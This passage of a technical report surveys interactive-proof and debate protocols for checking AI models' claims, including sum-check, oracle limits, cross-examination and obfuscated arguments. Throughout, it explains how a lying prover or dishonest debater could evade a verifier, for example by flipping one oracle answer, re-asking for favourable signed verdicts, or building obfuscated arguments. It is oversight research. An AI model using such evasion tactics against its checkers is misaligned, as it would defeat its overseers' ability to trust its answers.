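Suppose a lying prover claims that the total is 4, meaning that "x or y" is a tautology. He can't send X + 1, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. He can send 2X + 1, whose values add up to 1 + 3 = 4, and pass this check. But 2X + 1 and X + 1 agree only at X = 0, so he must then defend another false claim unless the verifier happens to pick r = 0. In that case, his next claim is true and the lie goes undetected.

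Suppose r is 5. The liar's formula gives 11, but f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) is 6. The true formula for f(5, Y) is 5 − 4Y, which adds up to 6, so he has to send a different formula, such as 5 + Y, which adds up to 11. The two formulas agree only at Y = 0. If the verifier picks s = 7, his new formula gives 12, but f(5, 7) = 5 + 7 − 35 = −23, which is 78 modulo 101, so the verifier rejects.

The verifier accepts only straight-line formulas, because f has degree 1 in each variable. Two different lines modulo a prime agree at no more than one value, so the liar has at most a 1 in 101 chance of going undetected in each round. Over both rounds, his chance is at most 2/101, or about 2%, whatever formulas he sends and however much computing power he has. Repeating the protocol once more with new random numbers cuts this to about 1 in 2,550.

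The prover must commit to each formula before it sees the next random number. A lying prover that knew in advance that r would be 5 could send 57X + 24. This formula passes the first check because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 24 + 81 = 105, which is 4 modulo 101. At X = 5 it gives 309, which is 6 modulo 101, the true value, so the prover could answer honestly from then on.

### What IP = PSPACE assumes

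The same method works for any logical formula. "Not x" becomes 1 − x, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. A formula with n variables is a tautology if its values add up to 2ⁿ, and sum-check can confirm that total modulo a prime larger than 2ⁿ. The prover's formulas may now have a higher degree, but the prime is so large that the chance of escape is negligible. Every tautology therefore meets the first of the four conditions, even if all its written proofs are exponentially long.

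In *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, Fortnow recalls having conjectured with Michael Sipser that some coNP questions had no interactive proofs. In 1989, Fortnow and three others proved that all coNP questions do. Adi Shamir then showed that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of questions for which a polynomial-time verifier, by questioning one prover, accepts a true "yes" with probability above 2/3 and a false one with probability below 1/3. Repeating the questioning can make the probability of error arbitrarily small.

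The definition of IP allows the prover unlimited computing power. The verifier is protected against lies however powerful the prover is, but an honest prover may need a great deal of computing power. To send the first formula for a tautology in 100 variables, it must in general add up the function over all settings of the other 99. No known method does this in polynomial time for every Boolean formula. For a real challenger, IP = PSPACE therefore turns many reach gaps into search gaps.

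The outlook is better for computations that a model can perform. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) builds on a protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum in which the honest prover's work grows only polynomially with the size of the computation. The verifier's work grows roughly with the length of the input plus the number of steps that must happen one after another, so the verifier saves a lot of work only if many steps can run in parallel. Whether training produces a prover that follows such a protocol depends on how the prover is rewarded, which this report discusses later.

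### Why the method fails with an oracle

In the last step of sum-check, the verifier worked out f(5, 7). It could do this even though 5 and 7 aren't truth values, because it had the formula for f and could put any numbers into it. Suppose instead that f(x, y) is an expert's verdict on one of four studies, labelled (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The verifier can ask the expert about any of the four, but it can't get f(5, 7) this way because no study has that label.

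The expert here is an oracle, a source of answers that the verifier can query but not inspect. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of an AI system told to review the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out studies with clear methodological flaws. Whether a flaw is clear is a matter of human judgement, so the correct result depends on what a person would say about each study. The system can predict those judgements, but checking every prediction would take as much expert time as doing the review by hand.

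Chang and colleagues proved that if a coin toss sets each of an oracle's answers, then with probability 1 IP differs from PSPACE and some coNP questions have no interactive proof. The gain for tautologies therefore doesn't carry over to similar questions about an oracle's answers. Without an oracle, a prover can write out a proof of any NP claim so that the verifier need read only a few randomly chosen bits of it. Fortnow showed that with a suitable oracle, for any fixed k, some NP claims have no such proof even if the verifier may read nᵏ bits, where n is the length of the question.

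The main example in Chang and colleagues' proof is a question whose answer changes if any one of the oracle's answers changes. Suppose the oracle is an expert who judges each of 1,000 studies sound or flawed, and a prover claims that the number of sound studies is odd when it is even. The prover picks one study at random, pretends that the expert gave the opposite verdict on it, and otherwise acts as an honest prover would. If the expert had really given that opposite verdict, the claim would be true and the verifier would accept it. So the verifier also accepts the false claim unless it asks the expert about that study.

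If the verdicts follow no pattern, nothing distinguishes the one that the prover reversed. A verifier that always accepts true claims from an honest prover, and that questions the prover on 50 studies, will accept the false claim at least 95% of the time. To reduce that probability below one third, it must question the prover on at least 667 of the 1,000 studies.

A realistic limit on the prover's computing power doesn't help. Cryptographers call a protocol an argument if it is secure only against provers with limited computing power, and succinct if checking takes much less effort than the computation itself. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) rules out succinct arguments for computations that query a random oracle, even if the verifier may question the prover over many rounds. For some computations of t steps, the verifier can't reduce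 its own oracle queries to a vanishing fraction of t. The dishonest prover stays within the limit because it just runs the honest prover's program with one oracle answer reversed, which takes hardly any extra computing power.

Human verdicts aren't coin tosses, and Fortnow warns against inferring much from random oracles. These theorems don't prove that nobody can check claims about human judgement efficiently. They rule out a general method that works whatever the oracle's answers are, so a designer who wants an efficient check must assume something more. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, assume a second prover that argues the other side, as the next section explains. With one prover, the extra assumption has to concern the computation or the oracle:

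| Extra assumption | What the oracle must do for a claim about 1,000 verdicts | Truths that become forced |
|---|---|---|
| A small share of wrong verdicts can't change the result | answer a random sample of the questions | results with a wide margin |
| A low-degree polynomial gives the verdicts | answer one question at a random point, which may match no real study | any result the prover can compute |
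| The oracle signs its verdicts | answer and sign all 1,000 | any result the prover can compute |

All three options also need a prover that can do the honest work, and they force correct results only if the oracle's answers are correct. If the expert is wrong about a study, the error carries into the result.

### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the result. Under this definition, a question can also change if it depends on an earlier answer that has changed.

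In their simplest protocol, the prover carries out the computation and lists every question it asks the oracle, along with the answer. It sends the verifier a hash of the list, a short fingerprint that fixes every entry. It then uses a standard cryptographic method to prove that it has a list with this fingerprint and that the computation, run with the listed answers, gives the claimed result. Finally, the verifier picks some entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and asks the oracle the same questions. It rejects if any answer is wrong.

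If more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, a number of checks proportional to 1/ε will probably find a wrong one. If fewer are wrong, the result is still correct.

If the claim is that at least 500 of the 1,000 studies are sound but only 300 are, a liar must alter at least 200 verdicts, a fifth of the list, and 14 random checks have a 95% chance of finding an altered one. If 499 are sound, the liar need alter only one verdict, and 14 checks have about a 1.4% chance of finding it. The challenger can then get the learner penalised for the true answer, "fewer than 500", almost as reliably as for the false one. These checks therefore force the learner to the true answer when the margin is wide, but give it almost no net push towards the truth when the margin is thin.

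Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement when the oracle is a person, because people make mistakes and a result that one mistake can overturn doesn't mean much. They suggest asking several people the same question, or rephrasing it, and taking the majority answer.

But their opening example is a legal contract in which every passage must be correct, so one bad clause is enough to make the contract incorrect. Majority voting guards against honest mistakes by the judges, but it doesn't make it easier to check a claim that depends on a single clause. Suppose the contract has 1,000 clauses and 11 people judge each one. A liar can hide a bad clause by altering at most six of the 11,000 answers. The verifier would need more than 4,000 random checks for a 95% chance of finding an altered answer, while one expert could check the whole contract with 1,000 judgements.

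The protocol also assumes that an honest prover knows the oracle's answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a prover's access to human judgement as the ability to simulate it, but a real model will sometimes mispredict a person's verdict. A prover that is right about 95% of verdicts would pass all 14 checks only 49% of the time, so the learner could deny the truth and escape about half the challenges. The verifier could allow a few mismatches, but it would then need a larger sample to tell an honest prover from a liar.

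The hash protects the verifier only if the prover can't find two lists with the same fingerprint. For designers who don't want to rely on cryptography, Chen and colleagues also give a protocol that holds against a prover with unlimited computing power. This protocol takes the verifier longer, because its running time includes a term that grows with ε times the number of oracle answers times the depth of the computation (the longest chain of steps that must run in sequence). If later questions depend on earlier answers, as when the verdict on a study decides whether the expert looks at its data, the number of questions to the oracle also grows with the number of layers of dependent questions. The prover must then send a checksum of each layer's answers at the start, which stops it from using slightly different lists of answers in different parts of the proof.

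### Oracles with algebraic structure

Fortnow argues that interactive proofs fail with oracles because they rely on algebra, and an arbitrary oracle has no algebraic structure. He shows that IP = PSPACE holds again if the oracle also answers questions about a polynomial that extends its ordinary answers. The oracle could then supply the value that the verifier needs at (5, 7).

Suppose the expert judges study (0, 0) flawed and the other three sound. If we write flawed as 0 and sound as 1, the only formula of degree 1 in each variable that fits these verdicts is x + y − xy. Reversing the verdict on (1, 1) changes the formula to x + y − 2xy. The two formulas differ whenever x and y are both nonzero, which is true of 10,000 of the 10,201 pairs modulo 101. Checking one random study would catch the reversed verdict 25% of the time, while checking the formula at one random pair catches it 98% of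 the time.

In Chen and colleagues' protocol for such oracles, the prover encodes its list of questions as one polynomial, G, and its list of answers as another, F. It commits to both and proves that the computation gives the claimed result with these questions and answers. The verifier then picks a random number u, has the prover reveal G(u) and F(u), and asks the oracle whether its answer to G(u) is F(u). If any answer on the list is wrong, F(u) differs from the oracle's answer to G(u) for almost every u, so one question is enough. The protocol relies on cryptography and is secure only against provers with limited computing power.

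The computation no longer has to be robust. The verifier can now check the claim that an odd number of studies are sound, or any other result that the prover can compute from the oracle's answers, even one that depends on a single entry.

But the oracle must answer questions that have no ordinary meaning, which a human expert can't do. A database operator can answer them by computing the polynomial from the stored entries, and Chen and colleagues mention the web as a possible example of such a database. In general, the polynomial's value at a random point depends on every entry, so the operator must process the whole database for each such answer, and the verifier must trust the operator to do it correctly.

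They also describe the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. If a low-degree formula predicted an expert's verdicts perfectly, the verifier could query the formula instead. Someone would first have to test the formula against the expert's verdicts, and every forced answer would still depend on the formula being correct in untested cases.

### Oracles that sign their answers

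The third option assumes nothing about the computation or any pattern in the answers. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) assumes that the oracle attaches a digital signature to each answer, covering both the question and the answer. Anyone with the oracle's public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the secret key can make one.

The prover runs the computation and collects a signed answer to every question it asks the oracle. It then sends the verifier a short cryptographic proof that it has a record of the computation in which every step follows the instructions and every signature is valid. The verifier could check the full record itself without asking the oracle anything, but that would take about as long as the computation. Chiesa and colleagues prove that the short proof works for every computation with a signed oracle, assuming that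 there are hash functions for which finding two inputs with the same hash is infeasible.

A liar who wants to change one of 1,000 verdicts must now forge a signature, even if the verifier never asks about that study. Training can therefore force the truth about whether the number of sound studies is odd, or whether every clause of a contract is acceptable, as long as the signer has answered all the questions involved.

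This arrangement saves the verifier's time but not the expert's. In the protocol for robust computations, the prover predicts the verdicts and the expert checks a sample, but here the expert must give and sign all 1,000 verdicts. If the learner drafts 10,000 contracts in training, each with 1,000 new clauses, the experts must sign ten million verdicts. Signing is more practical when many claims rely on the same verdicts, because a signed verdict on a study remains valid for every later claim about it. It also suits laboratory instruments and databases, where Chiesa and colleagues suggest that the laboratory or trusted hardware could sign.

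The verifier must trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to keep the key secret. The proof also treats the oracle as a fixed function, with one answer to each question, but people aren't always that consistent. If an expert might call a borderline study sound one day and flawed another, a prover could ask repeatedly and keep whichever signed verdict supported its claim. The signer can prevent this by recording each verdict and returning it whenever the question is repeated, although a prover could still try rewording the question.

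## Extend the verifier with an opposing prover

The verifier can also check long computations without algebra, signatures or wide margins by adding a second prover to debate the first. The defender argues for the learner's answer, the challenger argues against it, and a judge picks the winner. The basic theorems assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no mistakes.

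### A dispute about primes

Irving and colleagues show how a debate can settle how many primes there are below some huge number. A small case works the same way. Suppose the learner says there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are only six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13.

1. The defender has to split the total, and claims four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The judge checks that 4 + 3 = 7. The challenger disputes the second half.
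2. The defender claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. The challenger disputes 13 to 16.
3. The defender claims one prime in 13 and 14, and one in 15 and 16. The challenger disputes the second pair.
4. The defender claims that 15 is prime and 16 isn't. The challenger disputes 15, the judge finds that 15 = 3 × 5, and the defender loses.

The defender could have put the error elsewhere, but a false total must have at least one false half. If the total is true, an honest defender gives true counts at every level, so the challenger cannot win.

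Each round halves the range. To check a count of the primes below 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number of about 300 digits, the judge does 1,000 additions and tests whether one number is prime. The debaters have to do the counting, which would take about 10¹⁵⁰ steps with the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite.

### Alternating moves

In general, the judge is a polynomial-time procedure H that reads the question q and the debaters' moves and names a winner. If only the defender moves, it wins when some move x makes H(q, x) accept. That is the definition of NP, with x as the proof. If the challenger may reply with y, the defender needs a move that survives every reply:

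there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts.

Each further move adds another "there is" or "for every". A debate with a fixed number of moves, n, can settle questions at the nth level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of moves may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the debate can settle every question in PSPACE.

The proof uses the same halving as the dispute about primes. A machine with a polynomial amount of memory can run for 2ⁿ steps, but the judge can read its whole state at any moment. The defender states what the memory holds halfway through, the challenger says which half contains an error, and after n rounds they are arguing about a single step, which the judge checks. This method cannot decide problems outside PSPACE, because a machine with polynomial memory can work out who would win by trying the possible sequences of moves one after another.

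The challenger doesn't enlarge the class, because a single prover already reaches PSPACE. But unlike sum-check, a debate ends with one ordinary question, such as whether 15 is prime. The judge can ask an oracle that question, so the argument still works when the facts in dispute are human judgements.

A debate also changes who has to produce the evidence. A learner that denies the pigeonhole principle has to name a hole for every pigeon. The judge then finds two pigeons in one hole, so nobody needs a long refutation. For any question in PSPACE, an honest defender with unlimited computing power can always defend the true answer, so a debate can force that answer whether it is "yes" or "no".

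The halving argument can fail when the computation involves randomness. Suppose the question is what a noisy simulation typically produces. A dishonest defender can choose the noise so that every step looks plausible but the final result is very improbable, and the challenger has no wrong step to point to. The theorem holds again if the random numbers are fixed as part of the question, but Irving and colleagues doubt that real systems could learn to play the resulting game.

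The halfway state may also be too long for the judge to read. The defender can then describe it vaguely and choose what the description means after seeing which half the challenger disputes. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe this problem in *Writeup*, where people debated physics puzzles. One debater argued that when trapped air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone, which does displace more water, or the ice and air together, which don't, and the debater could switch between these meanings depending on the attack.

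Their remedy lets each debater question copies of the opponent from earlier in the debate, which don't know what has happened since. A debater who shifts between meanings of a term will then give contradictory answers, which the opponent can quote. In the idealised model, this raises the limit from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of questions for which every "yes" has a proof that takes at most exponential time to check. The remedy requires copying a debater's earlier state, which is easy with a model but impossible with a person.

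### Reading 23 bits

Barnes and colleagues call this questioning of copies "cross-examination". In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) use the term for a different procedure, which lets the judge skip nearly all of the debate. They describe the computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one.

1. The defender writes down the output of every gate.
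2. The challenger points to one gate whose stated output doesn't follow from its two inputs. If the final output contradicts the defender's own claim, the challenger can point to that instead.
3. The judge reads the address of the gate, its stated output and its two inputs, and checks that one gate.

For a circuit with s gates, the address takes log₂ s bits, so the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits in total. For about a million gates (2²⁰), that is 23 bits.

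Suppose the claim is that an expert judges an odd number of 1,000 studies to be sound. The defender goes through the studies in order and records after each one whether the count of sound studies so far is odd or even, which takes 999 gates. If the claim is false, at least one entry doesn't follow from the previous entry and the expert's verdict on the current study. The challenger gives the address of such an entry, and the judge reads 13 bits. At most two of those bits are expert verdicts, whereas a verifier questioning a single prover might need 667 verdicts.

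This protocol reduces how much the judge reads but requires a long transcript. In another protocol from the same paper, the debaters take turns choosing a path from the circuit's output back to one of its inputs. The transcript then has only one bit for each layer, but the judge reads all of it, plus the input bit where the path ends. For a circuit of a million gates in 1,000 layers, the judge reads 1,001 bits rather than 23, although the defender no longer has to write out a million values.

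Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question, can settle exactly the questions in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by giving the judge a reference text of polynomial length, which may depend on the question's length but not its content.

One direction of the proof applies cross-examination to the judge's computation. An ordinary debate about a PSPACE question has a polynomial-time judge, whose computation can be written as a circuit of polynomial size. After the debate, the defender writes out every gate of that circuit, the challenger points to one, and a new judge checks only that gate. Because the number of gates is polynomial in n, identifying one takes at most a constant times log n bits.

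For the other direction, consider a judge who reads ℓ bits and chooses each position based on the earlier bits. Across all possible runs, the judge can read fewer than 2^ℓ positions, which is polynomial in n when ℓ is proportional to log n. The debaters can drop every round that the judge could never read, and a polynomial-sized table can hold all the judge's rules and serve as the reference text.

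The same counting shows that the judge must read at least log₂ n bits if the answer depends on all n input bits, because it must be able to reach every one of them. For the 1,000 studies, that is 10 bits, compared with 13 for cross-examination. Proving that a particular question in NP needs much more would be hard. A proof that one needs log₂ n + 6 bits would also show that it needs circuits of at least 8n gates, and the best lower bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite for an explicit problem is about 5n.

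Under the theorem, around 20 queries are enough for a million-bit question only when the computation is not much larger than the question. For a computation with 10¹⁸ gates, the judge reads 63 bits, which is still very little, but one prover has to write out the 10¹⁸ values and the other has to find the wrong one. The judge also has to understand what the bits mean. When a person checks one step of an argument in English, the step may depend on definitions many pages earlier.

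Letting the judge toss coins reduces the reading only slightly. A judge who may err up to a third of the time must still read at least log₂ n − 3 bits, or 7 for the studies. Suppose two versions of the case differ only in the expert's verdict on one study, chosen at random. The defender argues honestly for one version and the challenger argues honestly for the other. The transcript is the same either way, so the judge can learn who is right only by checking that one verdict. A judge who reads fewer than log₂ n − 3 bits can reach fewer than an eighth of the studies, so it has to guess in more than seven-eighths of the cases and is wrong in half of those.

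An older theorem seems to contradict this, but it limits only how much of the debate the judge reads. Condon and three colleagues proved in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (1995) that a judge with a logarithmic number of coin tosses can settle every PSPACE question while reading only a constant number of bits of the debate. Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, later brought the length of such debates close to the size of the circuit that defines the original debate. Their judge may still read the whole question, and if the question consists of 1,000 expert verdicts, reading it in full is the expense that the designer wants to avoid.

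### Judges with constant memory

A person might be able to check any single step of a debate and still lose track of the whole. Irving and colleagues imagine a judge who can follow only three statements at a time in a debate of 100, and note that this judge can still settle PSPACE questions if the statements can be long enough. A stricter limit fixes the judge's total memory, however long the question is. This judge hears the debate one symbol at a time and can't go back. It can reread the question, but can keep track of only one position in it.

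Without coin tosses or secrets between the debaters, this judge can use a debate to settle only the regular questions, such as whether a text has an even number of letters, and it could settle those alone. Demirci and Say (2012) showed in *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness* that a fixed number of secret coin tosses lets the judge settle every question in P.

Checking whether a word reads the same backwards illustrates the method. A reader with two fingers could start one at each end and compare letters while moving inwards. The judge has only one finger, so the defender calls out the letters at both positions, and the judge tosses a coin to decide which position to follow. Suppose the learner claims that LEVER reads the same backwards. The first letter is L and the last is R, so the defender must misreport at least one to make them match, and the judge has at least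 an even chance of noticing.

That example needs no challenger. A single prover can use this method for any question in the class NL, such as whether a path connects two points in a network. The rest of P needs two players, because the general machine for P has several fingers and two kinds of step. The defender chooses the next move at one kind of step, and the challenger chooses it at the other. The defender calls out what is under every finger, and the judge secretly follows one of them.

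If the judge misses a false report, the imaginary machine can loop forever, and the judge never gets a second chance to catch the defender. Demirci and Say could make the chance of accepting a false claim as small as they liked only if they didn't count endless debates as errors. When they counted these debates, the bound on error was close to a half (15/32 for a machine with four fingers).

*Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (Gezer, 2026) solved this by letting the challenger concede a round. A challenger who hears a false report concedes at once. If the judge was following the misreported finger, it has already rejected the claim. Otherwise, it chooses a finger again and starts a new round, and it accepts the claim only after the defender has survived every round. With four fingers, a false claim survives a round with probability at most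 3/4, so 17 rounds and 34 coin tosses bring the error below 1%, regardless of the question's length. An honest defender of a true claim always wins. But if the challenger continues after a false report that the judge has missed, the debate may still run forever, so in training someone other than the judge would have to enforce a time limit.

The coin tosses must stay secret, or the defender would lie only about the fingers the judge isn't following. Demirci and Say cite a related result for judges limited to logarithmic memory and polynomial time. These judges can settle all of PSPACE if the coins are secret, but nothing outside NP if both debaters can see them.

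Hiding the challenger's messages from the defender is another way to extend what the judge can verify. *Probabilistic verifiers for asymmetric debates* (Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz, 2018) explains why. The defender writes out a long computation state by state, and the challenger marks the places where the judge should compare one state with the next. If the defender could see the marks, it could write correct steps only at the marks, and the challenger would appear to be lying. When the marks are hidden, the defender has to write every step correctly to avoid being caught.

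A judge with constant memory and no coins can decide only regular questions. Hiding all of the challenger's messages from the defender lets the judge also decide questions that need memory proportional to the question's length. Hiding only some of the messages lets the judge decide still more, because the defender can then respond to the challenger's public moves while the marks stay secret.

These theorems assume the defender's behaviour is fixed in advance. The challenger has to mark an error before the defender writes it, and the proof requires only that a suitable challenger exists for each defender. Demirci and colleagues point out that a defender who chooses at random where to err may escape detection. Language models normally sample their answers at random, so a designer can't rely on the guarantee without fixing the random numbers and giving the challenger a way to predict the defender.

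### Which truths become forced

All these results say that the side with the true answer has a winning strategy. In the earlier condition for a denial to lose, s × (f × v − e) × L > g, unlimited debaters and an error-free judge set f and v to 1 and e to 0 (or close to it, where the judge tosses coins). A denial then loses whenever s × L exceeds g, and the penalty can be modest if challenges are frequent. Under those assumptions, each kind of judge can enforce the following truths:

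| Judge | Challenger's messages | Truths it can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial time, n moves | visible | nth level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| Polynomial time, polynomially many moves | visible | PSPACE |
| The same, with questions to earlier copies of the debaters | visible | NEXP |
| Reads on the order of log n bits | visible | PSPACE/poly |
| Memory on the order of log n, polynomial time, secret coins | visible or hidden | PSPACE |
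| Constant memory, no coins | visible | regular questions |
| Constant memory, no coins | all hidden | NSPACE(n): memory proportional to the question's length, with guessing allowed |
| Constant memory, no coins | partly hidden | E: time 2^O(n) |
| Constant memory, a fixed number of secret coins | visible | P |
| Constant memory, a fixed number of secret coins | all hidden | PSPACE |
| Constant memory, a fixed number of secret coins | partly hidden | EXPTIME: time exponential in some power of n |

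The classes are so large that the result depends mostly on the assumption about computing power. Suppose a learner states how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and no debater can count them. The defender has to invent the counts for smaller ranges. Once the range has shrunk to a million numbers, the challenger can count the primes in it and will almost certainly find the defender's figure wrong. This happens even if the learner's total is true, because the defender still doesn't know the smaller counts. In the condition above, e is then about as large as f × v, and no penalty pushes the learner towards the truth.

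A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a post that ranks training proposals by the classes they reach under optimal play, raised a more general form of this objection. If no physical machine can solve problems outside P, and perfect play in a debate would solve them, then no trained model plays perfectly, and a theorem about perfect play doesn't establish that the model is safe. Another commenter replied that knowing what the optimum looks like is still worthwhile, as it is for other learning algorithms that never quite reach theirs.

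The objection is strong for the upper rows of the table but much weaker when the defender can run the disputed computation. Cross-examination then requires no superhuman ability, because the defender writes down values it has already computed and the challenger rechecks them gate by gate. So the most credible use of these theorems is to force truths that the debaters can work out in full but the judge can't, for lack of time, memory or access to the expert. Computations that the debaters can't run in full need a different analysis, one that shows the honest side can find the flaw with the power it has.

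A capable challenger enforces nothing unless it objects. Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is honest, and so to accept whatever both agree on. This rule is harmless under perfect play, but Irving and colleagues suggest giving both debaters the same weights to keep them evenly matched, and two copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes. If both believe a falsehood, the challenger has no reason to dispute it, and the learner can go on denying the truth without penalty. Irving and colleagues also describe how training could undo its own success. Once both debaters are honest, they get no practice at exposing lies and may forget how, so the first one to lie again wins for a while.

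## Check that the honest side can find the flaw

In the dispute about the primes from 1 to 16, the challenger always knew which half of the range to attack because it could count the primes itself. A weaker challenger may know that an answer is false, and that the argument for it must contain a wrong step, but have no feasible way to find that step. This is a search gap, because the judge would reject the step if the challenger pointed to it. Until the challenger can find it, the learner can deny the truth without penalty.

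Take RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes that nobody is known to have found. Suppose the learner says that it is prime. Fast tests show that it is composite, so both debaters know the answer is false. The defender can still argue for it:

1. Every composite number has a factor no larger than its square root. The defender picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no factor from 2 up to X, and none from X up to the square root.
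2. One of these claims is false. The defender has chosen X so that the factor is equally likely to lie on either side, and the challenger has to guess which claim to dispute.
3. The defender splits the disputed range in the same way, and they continue until one number is left, which the judge tests by division.

The dispute takes about 1,024 rounds. A challenger that always chose the correct half to dispute would find the factor, so locating the flaw is as hard as factoring the number. A challenger that guesses has about a 1 in 2¹⁰²⁴ chance of succeeding, because after one wrong guess the defender is defending a true claim.

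Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, call an argument obfuscated if it is too large to search and has only a few wrong steps, and neither debater knows where they are. The challenger can honestly say only that any particular step is probably right.

The challenger could offer its own argument, giving the result of a fast test and a proof that the test is reliable. But the defender can then object, as the challenger did, that some step of the proof must be wrong although it can't say which. A judge who checks a few steps of each argument will find no errors in the honest one and almost certainly none in the dishonest one.

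Barnes and Christiano don't expect this case to defeat a real debate. The challenger could explain that a flaw in the test's proof would be much easier to find than a factor, so the lack of a known flaw is some evidence that the proof is correct. A designer could also have the verifier run the test itself, as it did when it used 2⁹⁰ to show that 91 is composite, but other obfuscated arguments offer no such shortcut.

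### Obfuscation in human debates

Barnes and Christiano met the problem while testing debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions, such as what happens to a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they were studying. The recipe has three steps:

1. Choose a subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong. It should be strong enough to help your case if it is false and you are allowed to assume it.
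2. Argue that the subclaim is true and that your answer follows from it.
3. Defend both of those statements in the same way.

A version in pure logic shows why this works. Let F be the false answer and A a statement that neither debater can settle. The defender claims "A" and "if A then F". Exactly one of these is false, and which one depends on whether A is true. To defend "A", the defender picks another unsettled statement, B, and claims "if B then A" and "if (if B then A) then A". If A is false, exactly one of these is false, and which one depends on whether B is true. Treating "if A then F" the same way gives four statements, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, only one of which is false.

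Honest arguments about the same physics questions looked much the same. Barnes and Christiano drew two of them as trees of subclaims, and each had about 30 entries with less than half the tree filled in. At the ends of the branches, the two sides' probabilities were never further apart than about 100% and 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. So a challenger could find the right subclaim and still lose because the judge misjudged it.

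Barnes and Christiano built these arguments themselves and did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws. The results therefore show that people can write such arguments, but not how often the arguments succeed. Models might be better than people at writing them.

If the challenger can find flaws only by searching at random, a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search, or robust enough that a false conclusion would require many flaws. For debaters with unlimited computing power, copies of earlier debaters had raised the limit to the complexity class NEXP. Barnes and Christiano think the limit falls to MA for debaters restricted to polynomial time. MA contains the questions for which a polynomial-time verifier can check a proof of a "yes" answer using coin tosses. They believe many important decisions have no argument that is small or robust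 enough.

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a milder remedy, which lets a debate end undecided if neither side makes a complete and convincing case. The judge then no longer has to reward an obfuscated argument. But unless the learner is penalized for an undecided debate, the learner can keep its false answer.

### Write out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate, a 2024 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, avoids obfuscation by never splitting the claim. As in cross-examining a circuit, the defender writes out every step, the challenger points to a wrong one, and the judge checks only that step. When a step needs human judgement, the defender predicts what a person would say, and the judge asks a person at most one question.

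The challenger finds the wrong step by redoing the computation. If the computation takes T steps, the honest side needs time proportional to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however large T is.

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so a second version has the defender state a probability for each human answer. The two debaters then toss coins together to draw an answer with that probability, so the defender can't pick whichever random outcome suits it. The challenger may dispute a probability, and the judge tests it by asking people the question several times.

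This protocol does not cover truths whose arguments are too long to write out in steps that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a model that answers quickly using patterns it learned in training, even though a full justification might be about as long as the training data.

Suppose the model's own reasoning has 1,000 steps, and each would take 1,000 smaller steps to justify to a person, so the full argument has a million steps. If the challenger knows which of the first 1,000 steps is wrong, the defender can write those steps and expand only the one the challenger picks, for a total of 2,000. But it's possible that neither side knows which step is wrong. The challenger would then have to expand all of them, which brings the total back to a million.

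One proposed repair lets the challenger show that the defender claims knowledge it doesn't have. In the RSA-2048 debate, the challenger would multiply two large primes of its own choosing and ask a fresh copy of the defender whether the product has a factor in a given interval. The challenger knows the answer, so it can expose a defender that always says "no factor here". This works only if the challenger can make up problems with a hidden solution and the defender can't tell them from real ones.

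Some problems don't allow this. Suppose the task is to find an input that makes a cryptographic hash function produce a rare kind of output. Anyone can check a solution quickly, but the challenger can't prepare a problem with a known solution without doing the search itself. A fresh copy of the defender might also output "I don't know". The challenger would then need to show that its invented problem is as hard as the disputed one, and nobody has found a general way to do that.

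### Let the challenger state probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer require the challenger to know where the flaw is. It only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true:

1. The defender answers the question, and the challenger states how likely it is that the correct answer is "yes". The defender gets a small reward, which is larger on average the more probable the challenger considered the defender's answer.
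2. The defender splits the question into subclaims, and says whether the challenger's last probability was too high, too low or about right.
3. The challenger gives a joint probability distribution for the subclaims, which covers every combination of true and false.
4. A trusted random draw from that distribution makes each subclaim true or false, and a rule agreed in advance turns the result into an answer to the question. If the defender named the right direction in step 2, it gains the gap between this answer and the challenger's earlier probability. If it named the wrong direction, it loses that amount. The challenger's score moves the opposite way.
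5. The defender picks a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

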